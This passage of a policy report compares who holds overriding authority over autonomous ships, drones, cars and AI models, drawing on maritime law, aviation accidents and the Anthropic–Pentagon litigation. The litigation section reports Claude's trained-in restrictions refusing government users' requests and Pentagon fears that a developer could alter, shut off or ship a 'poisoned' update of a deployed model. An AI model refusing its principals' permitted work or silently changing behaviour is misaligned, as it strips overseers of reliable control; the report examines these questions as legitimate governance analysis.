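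SOLAS regulation V/34-1 should cover that pressure, since it binds others besides the shipping company. The ISM Code's clause on overriding authority is less certain to apply to the centre. It binds the company operating the ship, and IMO asks only for a "similar approach" when certifying the firm that runs the centre. A careful flag state would require the same clause in both firms' procedures.

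### The German technical supervisor

Germany divides authority over driverless cars differently. Sections 1d to 1f, which parliament added to the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) in 2021, place the duties of a deployer on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle at their own expense. The keeper must ensure that a human being carries out the tasks of "technical supervision".

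The technical supervisor doesn't drive and need not watch the car continuously. The law gives this person two main powers. The supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time, and the car must then put itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe. The supervisor can also approve a manoeuvre that the car would not make on its own.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. Because this would break a traffic rule, the car must first put itself into the minimal-risk condition. It then proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre or leave the car where it is. Even after approval, the car must check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

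The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function without delay when the car signals the need. If the car has stopped itself, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and arrange any measures needed for road safety. The car must signal early enough for the supervisor to act, and must enter the minimal-risk condition if its radio link fails.

Under the German design, a supervisor can always stop the car but can get it moving again only if the software finds no danger to people. Commercial pressure mostly favours moving, since a parked car earns nothing, so the design is strictest about the choice a company is most likely to push for. It would be harder to apply to ships or drones, because a car can usually wait at the roadside, while a ship may have nowhere safe to stop and a hovering drone uses up its battery.

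The keeper can still pressure the supervisor to stop the car less often, and sections 1d to 1f contain no equivalent of V/34-1 to forbid it.

### When the company overrules itself

The most serious problem for the deployer view is the conflict between safety and commercial interest, which V/34-1 addresses. If the company holds the authority, the same organisation has both the power to refuse and the wish to deliver.

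The delivery firm from the earlier example has 300 parcels waiting on a December afternoon. The wind is just below the permitted limit and rising. A coordinator wants to bring the drones in, but the operations supervisor, who spoke to the largest customer an hour ago, thinks they can fly until dark. Both opinions are defensible, and the firm's rules give the decision to the operations supervisor. Stopping would certainly cost the firm money that day, while a crash is unlikely but could hurt someone in the street.

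A company needs some outside constraint, and regulators have several to offer. Defenders of the view can reply that a crash is bad for business, but so was losing ships, and that did not prevent the management errors that led to the ISM Code.

A permit or certificate lets the regulator refuse or cap an operation and punish a company that breaks the conditions. This strongly constrains how many drones the firm may fly and where. It has little effect on the argument on that December afternoon, because the limits allow both choices.

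A safety management system covers more of the company's internal decisions. It requires managers to look for hazards, write down how they will control them and check that the controls work. A firm might, for instance, decide in advance, with no customer pressing for a delivery, that drones return when the wind reaches a certain speed. But the FAA proposes to require such a system only of certificate holders, so a package company with 100 drones could stay under a permit and not have one. According to DLA Piper, industry associations complained that full systems would be a barrier for small operators, so the FAA is under pressure to require less.

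A system's contents also matter more than its name. If it lacks the limit on the company's own power that the ISM Code requires, it may be excellent at finding hazards and still let the sales side win the argument over how to respond to them.

Audits let an outsider compare the procedures with what staff actually do. In a joint list of concerns, AOPA (2025) and other crewed-aviation groups asked the FAA for robust audits of the data services that help keep aircraft apart, with clear bans on conflicts of interest. The request is reasonable because, as Crowell & Moring point out, the proposal would let an operator act as its own data service. The same company would then fly the drones and run the service that warns of conflicts between them and other traffic.

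Audits happen after the event, though, when some of the evidence may be gone. IMO calls for yearly surveys of autonomous ships and their centres, but sets a minimum of only 30 days for keeping electronic logs. An owner that kept logs only that long would have deleted most of the year's detailed data before the surveyor came. Written records might survive, but they're less likely to show that a coordinator asked to stop and was told to carry on.

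The remaining issue is how to protect the person who wants to stop. AIR21, the American aviation whistleblower law, forbids airlines to punish employees for reporting suspected safety violations. It is uncertain whether the law covers companies flying under Part 108, because a surveying firm, for example, may not count as an air carrier. Pilot Institute also recommended drawing on NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system, where people can describe safety problems in confidence.

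Both would help someone who speaks up afterwards, but they would not have brought the drones in that afternoon, and a coordinator who objects to flying in lawful wind has no violation to report. V/34-1 does more for a master because it protects the decision itself. A regulator could give coordinators a smaller version of it, under which the company may ground any aircraft but may not overrule a coordinator who wants to bring one down. The deployer would keep its power over the whole fleet, except the power to insist on flying, and would have to accept some unnecessary landings.

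## The view that the developer should keep a share

The delivery firm whose drones drifted after a software update could ground its fleet, but it couldn't repair the update or easily find out whether other firms flying the same software had seen the same drift. The developer can repair the update, and it is likely to hear about drift at other firms because all its customers complain to it.

This ability to correct a fault in every fleet at once is the best argument for leaving the developer some authority. The developer also knows the agent's limits. Suppose the firm behind our container ship's navigation software tested it in waves of up to four metres. In five-metre waves the software might steer well for an hour, and the master ashore would have good reason to trust it. Only the developer would know that nobody had tested it in waves that high. The developer could put that in the manual,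 so this second argument weakens as the developer discloses more.

The developer also decides much of what a supervisor can see and stop. The pilot at Nogales could not change the confusing levers or the single alarm tone during the flight. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls such a mismatch between responsibility and the means to act a "capability gap". Software design can create that gap years before the voyage.

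The developer therefore has power over the ship whether or not any rule grants it, and it makes sense to define that power and attach duties to it. The developer also has less reason than the shipping company to press on through bad weather, because it gains nothing from an early berth. But admitting a fault may reduce its sales and invite product-liability claims, so it may be slow to use its power when the ships most need it.

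### Limits, updates and stopping

A share of authority could mean any of three powers. The developer can set limits beforehand, for instance by building the software not to steer in waves above four metres. The developer can also change the agent later by sending an update, or keep the means to stop it while it is working.

Limits are the easiest of these to work with, because the shipping company can read them before it buys, the master can plan around them, and applying them requires no phone call. But the developer has to foresee the situation. If the waves reach four and a half metres when the ship is two days from port, software that simply shuts off makes matters worse. A limit therefore needs a fallback state or a person ready to steer.

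Updates let the developer fix problems it failed to foresee. If the software misreads the lights of fishing boats, one update could correct the fault overnight on 200 ships belonging to 30 owners. A bad update could just as quickly give all 200 a new fault. Even after a good update, a master who has spent two years learning how the software behaves has to relearn part of it.

Of the powers the developer might keep, stopping the agent in use is the hardest to defend at sea. The developer's engineers can see the software's data but may know too little about the surrounding traffic to judge whether the ship can stop there safely. This power could still matter if the shipping company has not noticed a serious fault.

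The three powers overlap because an update can tighten a limit or add a remote stop. A developer that can install updates without anyone's consent therefore has, in effect, all three.

### What IMO asks of developers

Paragraph II/10.5 of the MASS Code gives developers duties but no authority over a ship. Entities "developing, deploying or operating software" should have mechanisms to ensure accountability and the software's proper operation. An auditor should be able to examine the software and trace it to those entities. IMO also calls for oversight, impact assessment and due diligence throughout the software's working life.

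IMO names the three kinds of entity together without dividing the duties between them. After the collision with the fishing boat, investigators should be able to find out who wrote the navigation software, but they could not tell from II/10.5 whether the developer or the shipping company should have caught the fault. Neves da Luz separates this accountability from the master's responsibility for operating the ship, and both from legal liability, which the code does not settle.

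Under other paragraphs, each autonomous system should have an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which it works as intended, such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The system should be able to detect whether it is still within that range. The developer is the obvious source for these figures, but those figures do not determine what the whole ship may do. Under II/8.3.3, one system can leave its domain without forcing the ship into a fallback state, provided the ship as a whole can still operate within its own limits. When our ship meets waves above four metres, a remote operator may be able to take over the steering and continue the voyage.

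II/8.2.5 calls for a new review of the ship's concept of operations, the document describing how the ship works, whenever its software changes. The paragraph does not require the review to happen before the update goes live, or the master to agree to the update. Neves da Luz suggests that IMO's trial period should include updates that change how tasks are allocated, which would be a good way to expose this problem.

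The code's paragraphs on human control give the crew and remote operators the means to intervene, but don't mention the developer. The code even classes people in the centre for maintenance as "third parties", outside the operation of the ship. If the developer kept a remote stop, the owner would also have to protect it from hackers.

### Britain's two responsible companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more clearly. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for ensuring that an authorised car continues to meet the legal test of driving itself safely and lawfully. Some cars will have a "user in charge", a person inside who must be able to take over when prompted. While the car is driving itself, the Act generally protects this person from prosecution for how it drives.

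Other cars, such as driverless taxis, will have no user in charge. These need a second responsible body, a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company may fill both roles.

If a driverless taxi stops across a tram line, the operator has to deal with that taxi and its passengers. If taxis of the same model keep stopping on tram lines in other cities, the self-driving entity has to find and correct the fault. This division fits the case for a developer's share well, because the developer handles what is common to every vehicle while the deployer handles the journey. The government can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, so the public does not have to rely on the developer to halt its own product.

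The Act became law in May 2024, but the full system is not yet in operation because the authorisation and licensing schemes need detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward pilots of taxi- and bus-like services, under a separate permit scheme, to spring 2026.

### Whose instructions an AI model follows

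A developer of ship software can express many of the software's limits as numbers. A general-purpose AI model takes instructions in ordinary language and may receive conflicting ones from several people, so its developer also has to decide whose instructions come first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out this order, and both companies train their models to follow these documents.

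OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds a product on its model, while Anthropic calls this kind of business an "operator". In this report, these businesses are deployers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers.

In the December 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's rules come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Below them are defaults that the deployer or the user can change. A parcel company could restrict its customer-service agent to questions about deliveries, but could not instruct it to help someone make a chemical weapon or to carry out targeted political manipulation. Users can change whatever OpenAI and the deployer have left open, such as the tone of the answers.

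Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar order, though explicitly not a strict one. Deployers can restrict what Claude does, change its defaults and give users more latitude, up to the level they have themselves. They cannot remove Anthropic's absolute prohibitions or turn Claude against its users. Whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services when life is at risk. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

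On safety, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when the parties disagree. Anthropic justifies this on the grounds that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it is wiser than its customers. This comes close to giving the developer overriding authority, and is almost the opposite of the protection that SOLAS regulation V/34-1 gives a ship's master.

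Neither ranking is a law, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow either one. Deployers also have legal duties that no developer's document can remove, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. One of Anthropic's specialised products was the subject of a lawsuit over how much say a developer should have.

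### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of Anthropic models for national security work. The terms of use prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

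On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain defence work.

The Pentagon's first argument is about who should decide, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never have "any veto power" over the department. This is a good argument because a government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The uncertainty could exist even if the vendor never used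 its control, because commanders would still have to plan for the possibility.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that was the offer, it was a poor way to share authority, because an officer may have to act before the company answers the phone. But Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

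Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the proposed restrictions by appealing to the developer's knowledge, telling the Pentagon that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people.

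The argument supports the ban on mass surveillance less fully. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about how the model behaves. But Anthropic also thought that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. The company may well be right, and a supplier can refuse to sell for that reason, but testing a model does not give it special authority to decide what the law should allow.

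### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Much of the Pentagon's fear concerned interference during an operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence about its technical access that covers all three powers, and the government did not rebut it.

The two prohibitions in the usage policy were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic had to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested before approving it for use. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down.

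The government's argument changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summary judgment stage, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude, and that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

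The remaining power was the update, through which a developer could acquire the other two. The Pentagon could test a new model, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Lin replied that many defence technology vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case against this particular company depended on trust.

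### One ruling for each side

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the government had denied the company due process. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened, days before the designation, to force Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

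The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different statute, and that designation went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on regulation.

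Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The one in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the one in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. An open refusal by an American company fits the second definition much more easily.

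Even so, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, summarises both opinions in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority judged the risk by what Anthropic does, not why it does it. Henderson thought that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

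The courts also emphasised different facts. The majority in Washington relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Lin gave more weight to the two disputed prohibitions, which existed only in writing. Lin did discuss Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

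The majority's worry about trained-in restrictions is reasonable. Someone who relies on an agent in an emergency needs to know what it will refuse to do, and a supervisor cannot look that up in a trained model the way they can look up a wave limit in a manual. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. But this opacity is a reason for caution with every such model, including those whose developers accept "all lawful uses".

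The appeal ruling allows one very powerful deployer to treat a developer's limits as a security risk and exclude the developer's products from the department's supply chain, but it doesn't forbid developers to set limits. A shipping company that disliked its supplier's limits could only negotiate or buy elsewhere.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the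 full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's victory in California does not remove the other designation. The government told the appeals court in September that the two designations were separate actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 Act.

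A shipping company worried about interference could ask its developer for the arrangement the Pentagon had with Claude Gov, in which the software has no remote stop and stays the same until the customer has tested and accepted a new version. The master would then know that nobody could change the ship's behaviour mid-voyage. But each of the 30 owners would have to decide when to install the correction for fishing-boat lights, and some would put it off. Regulators could set a deadline for urgent safety updates that leaves owners time to test them and install them in port.

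## The view that it should go to whoever can act in time, even the machine

The fourth view holds that the authority to act should go to whoever can still act in time. It is based on cases in which, for example, the satellite link to our container ship drops and a fishing boat crosses ahead. The software can still turn the ship, but the master, the shipping company and the developer cannot.

The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In its mild form, authority moves between person and machine as their abilities change, but the person can always take it back. In its strong form, the machine sometimes has final authority.

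### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, built a framework for the mild form around four terms:

- Ability is having the means to do a task, including the time and information as well as the skill.
- Authority is being allowed to do it.
- Control is actually influencing what happens.
- Responsibility is a duty that someone takes on beforehand and answers for afterwards.

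They also distinguish permission to control something from permission to change who controls it. Overriding authority is closer to the second kind.

Under the framework, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A master ashore whose link to the ship has failed has authority without ability. Software that detects the fishing boat but may only sound an alarm has ability without authority. A supervisor who must answer for a setting that only the developer can change has responsibility without authority, which the researchers call unfair.

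A car can also end up with nobody steering, if the person thinks the machine is doing it and the machine is set up to leave the steering to the person. The researchers worried more about this than about both steering at once, which mostly annoys the driver. Their cars gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken it, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver never responded, the car stopped somewhere safe and waited.

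When a crash was too close for the driver to react, the car could take control without asking. Under the researchers' rule, a driver who cannot react should then lose the authority to interfere. The researchers knowingly broke this rule and let the driver take control back, because the law required it.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that machines sometimes need to take authority from people. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver doesn't. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. With a warning, the chance of avoiding the accident is:

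P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

If the computer brakes by itself, the last factor, whether the driver responds, no longer matters. Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, and more if any drivers fail to respond. With invented figures of 95%, 99% and 80% for the three factors in order, a warning works about 75% of the time and automatic braking about 94%.

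The drawback is false alarms. A computer that misreads a safe road is as likely to brake wrongly as to warn wrongly, but braking wrongly may get the car hit from behind. Much also depends on how rare real emergencies are, which the formula leaves out. If one occasion in 10,000 is an emergency and the computer misreads one safe occasion in 1,000, it will brake wrongly about ten times for every real emergency.

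Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer could block the steering completely, or make the wheel stiffer so that the driver can still force the turn. The complete block prevents the most accidents. In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept the block, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. People may object more when a machine stops them from doing what they want than when it does something they failed to do.

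### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground control. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

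BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence in universal time, two hours behind local time:

- 21:34:42: TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
- 21:34:49: The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- 21:34:56: As the Tupolev's nose went down, its TCAS called for a climb. The Boeing's called for a descent, and its captain obeyed.
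- 21:34:59: A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that the system said to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down".
- 21:35:03: The controller repeated the order, and then placed the Boeing to the Tupolev's right. It was on the left.
- 21:35:19: The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not notice the message.
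- 21:35:24: The Tupolev's TCAS called for a steeper climb. Both aircraft were still descending.
- 21:35:32: They collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people died.

The controller had much in common with a remote supervisor of several ships. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights, so the controller was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert without the controller's knowledge. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone. After ordering the descent, the Zurich controller turned back to a third aircraft, an Airbus coming in to land.

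The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending, as the controller had ordered, against the TCAS instruction. The BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international and national regulations on TCAS, and the Tupolev operator's manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

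In a similar incident in January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard almost collided after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). Under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict.

Three months after the Überlingen collision, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, require pilots everywhere to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller has ordered the opposite. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly. Pilots must now follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

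This is good evidence for the strong form, because the machine had better information than the person. The two TCAS units had coordinated their instructions, but the controller did not know that either had issued one. However, the priority rule only works if everyone follows it. The Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, which led to a fatal collision. The rule also leaves the pilots at the controls, with a narrow right to refuse.

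### Pulling up without the pilot

The US Air Force has gone further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the flying. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a tight turn or concentrate too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. When the system detects that a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system saved a pilot who had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre.

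The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These numbers are small for many years of flying, but the benefit is hard to dispute when a pilot is unconscious and cannot respond to a warning. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

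The designers kept the machine's authority narrow. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, lists as one requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Waiting that long gives an attentive pilot time to pull up first, which should keep false alarms rare. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog notes, and so keeps final authority while conscious.

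### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software that could counteract the pilots' inputs. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, since a steep angle can lead to a stall. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle.

In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight, the pilots brought it back up, and the cycle repeated many times until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

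Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew were fighting a system they had never heard of. The Ethiopian crew knew more and cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. But this override was of little use by then because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they switched the power back on.

In the framework's terms, MCAS lost its ability when the sensor failed, but kept its authority. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. The new version also acts only once for each high-angle event, and always weakly enough for the pilots to counter it with the control column. A machine with final authority needs a way to detect that its information is bad, and to lose its authority when that happens.

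### What ships and drones do when the link is lost

A crewless ship has no pilot to hand control back to. Under II/8.4 of the MASS Code, a ship that leaves its operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely, should enter a predefined fallback state. Someone has to define beforehand how the ship enters that state, what it does there and how it recovers, and all of this should be testable. The state should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, and if none of them is enough, a contingency plan applies.

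Under III/17.2.9, someone should monitor the connection, and measures should be in place to deal with a failure, including a fallback state "when necessary". A lost link therefore does not automatically trigger a fallback state, and a ship in mid-ocean might continue along its approved route for ten minutes. But if it has lost communication after a security incident, it should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until secure control returns.

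IMO also provides that if intruders compromise a ship's own centre, a separate mechanism should cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state or accept control from another location, possibly on board. The centre can reconnect only after someone has confirmed that it is secure. This is sensible, since otherwise an intruder at the master's console would have the master's power. But a false detection could lock out the real master, and IMO does not specify who decides to disconnect the centre.

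Drones usually have a simpler preset. After losing contact for some seconds, a typical small drone climbs to a chosen height and flies back to its launch point, hovers, or lands where it is. The operator picks the height before take-off, and the return is safe only if that height clears every obstacle on the way. The drone that crashed at Nogales had a more elaborate routine, but its first step was to climb, which the drone couldn't do because its engine had stopped. Each of these presets relies on an assumption about what will still work, or what will be in the way, when the link fails.

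### Letting a model choose the manoeuvre

A fixed fallback state can't take account of what the camera shows. A diver's flag means people may be under the water nearby, but ordinary collision-avoidance software treats it as a small object to steer around. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, could choose a cautious manoeuvre for the period between an alert and a person taking control. They designed it around a draft of the MASS Code.

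The model can only choose one of up to 15 short, straight paths or hold position. Other software identifies the water in the camera image and draws paths that stay clear of everything else. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot, without changing the voyage plan, until the alert clears or a person takes over. If the model gives no valid answer, the boat holds position.

The researchers tried the method on 40 harbour scenes containing diver's flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them approved it. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes, based on the majority of three attempts. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest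 to starboard was acceptable in 50%.

These figures are uncertain because they come from only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence intervals are 52% to 80% for the model and 31% to 60% for holding position. The models often missed diver's flags or mistook a distant person in the water for a buoy. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 68% is probably out of date, but the limits of using a single forward camera and straight paths remain.

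The researchers also ran the system five times on a small research vessel in a harbour, with operators ashore. In each run, someone raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path around a diver's flag, and the operator took over by joystick and brought the boat to the dock. The sequence worked, but the model needed about 30 seconds to choose, which is a long time if the danger is close. The trial did not test whether the system could raise the alert by itself, or whether one operator could take over while watching other vessels.

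When an operator took over, the joystick had half its normal effect at once and gradually rose to full strength as the automatic steering faded out. If the signal failed partway through, the boat went back to automatic control. The gradual handover avoids a moment when nobody is steering, but for a short period both the person and the software are steering. Operators in the trial wanted the screen to show clearly and constantly whether they or the software had control.

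### Who decides what is safer

One might allow a machine to act on its own only to make things safer. It could slow down or turn away when nobody has acted, and a person could reverse the decision later. Automatic braking needs only this permission. Permission to refuse an order is much broader, because the machine could then override someone who is present and informed. A system that completely blocks a lane change needs this broader permission.

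The smaller permission is easier to accept, but it depends on somebody knowing in advance what "safer" means. That is fairly easy for a fighter about to hit the ground, because there is one danger, the aircraft can compare its path with a map of the terrain, and pulling up is nearly always right. The harbour scenes had no such rule. Holding position, which sounds cautious, failed to win the raters' approval in more than half of them.

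Other vessels make it harder still. TCAS can coordinate the instructions it gives two aircraft, but our container ship can't coordinate with a fishing boat that has no such system. The collision regulations tell both vessels what to do, but if the ship suddenly stops when the fishing boat expects it to hold its course, the stop may cause a collision.

A company can still settle much of this beforehand by choosing a fallback for each part of the voyage. In open water the ship might slow down and continue. Near a busy strait it might head for a particular anchorage, and in a narrow channel it might keep going until it has room to stop. The master has to approve the voyage plan anyway, and could approve the fallbacks with it. When the link drops, the software would then be carrying out the master's decision, although the master would have made it hours earlier without knowing about the fishing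 boat.

I would be much more reluctant to let the software refuse an order from a master who is connected and understands the situation. Masters sometimes beach a sinking ship to save it, and software that refused every course into shallow water would prevent this. The stiffer steering wheel suggests a better design, in which the software warns the master, asks for a second, deliberate confirmation, and then obeys.

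## Whether the law accepts a master who is not on board

A person ashore can have overriding authority over a ship only if the law recognises that person as its master. The MASS Code allows this, but it is voluntary. The treaties and national laws that give the master authority were written when nobody could command a ship without being on board, and many of them don't specify where the master must be.

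### Command or presence

Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as a "person (except a pilot) having command of a ship". The United States Code refers to the individual in command of a vessel, and Australia's two main shipping statutes use the words "command or charge". French and Belgian law extend the title to anyone who effectively exercises command. The words could fit someone in an office, though lawmakers were probably thinking of an officer who steps in when the captain falls ill.

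*The Shipmaster in Remote & Autonomous Operations*, a law thesis by Jokiranta (2019), compared such definitions and concluded that the chief operator of a centre ashore can be the master, because the role depends on command and qualifications. Kongsberg Maritime, a supplier of autonomous-ship technology, supported the thesis, but the conclusion is a fair reading of the texts. The opposing view is that lawmakers didn't mention presence on board because they took it for granted. A textbook by Cartner, Fiske and Leiter defines the master as a person who "lives on a vessel".

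The Comité Maritime International (CMI), which brings together national maritime law associations, sent its members a questionnaire on crewless ships. The CMI asked whether the master could be the chief remote controller ashore, the chief programmer, or someone "designated" as responsible on paper but not involved in running the ship. The Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand replied that under Australian law the controller could possibly be the master, if the technology gave that person much the same control as on board. It ruled out the programmer, because setting a ship's parameters in advance is not the same as commanding it, and the designated person, who would have no part in running the ship.

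A test of actual command can also count against a master ashore. In 1957 a US appeals court held that a master must be one in fact, not "in name alone". If a master ashore was responsible for too many ships to direct any of them, a court applying this test might find that the ships had no master.

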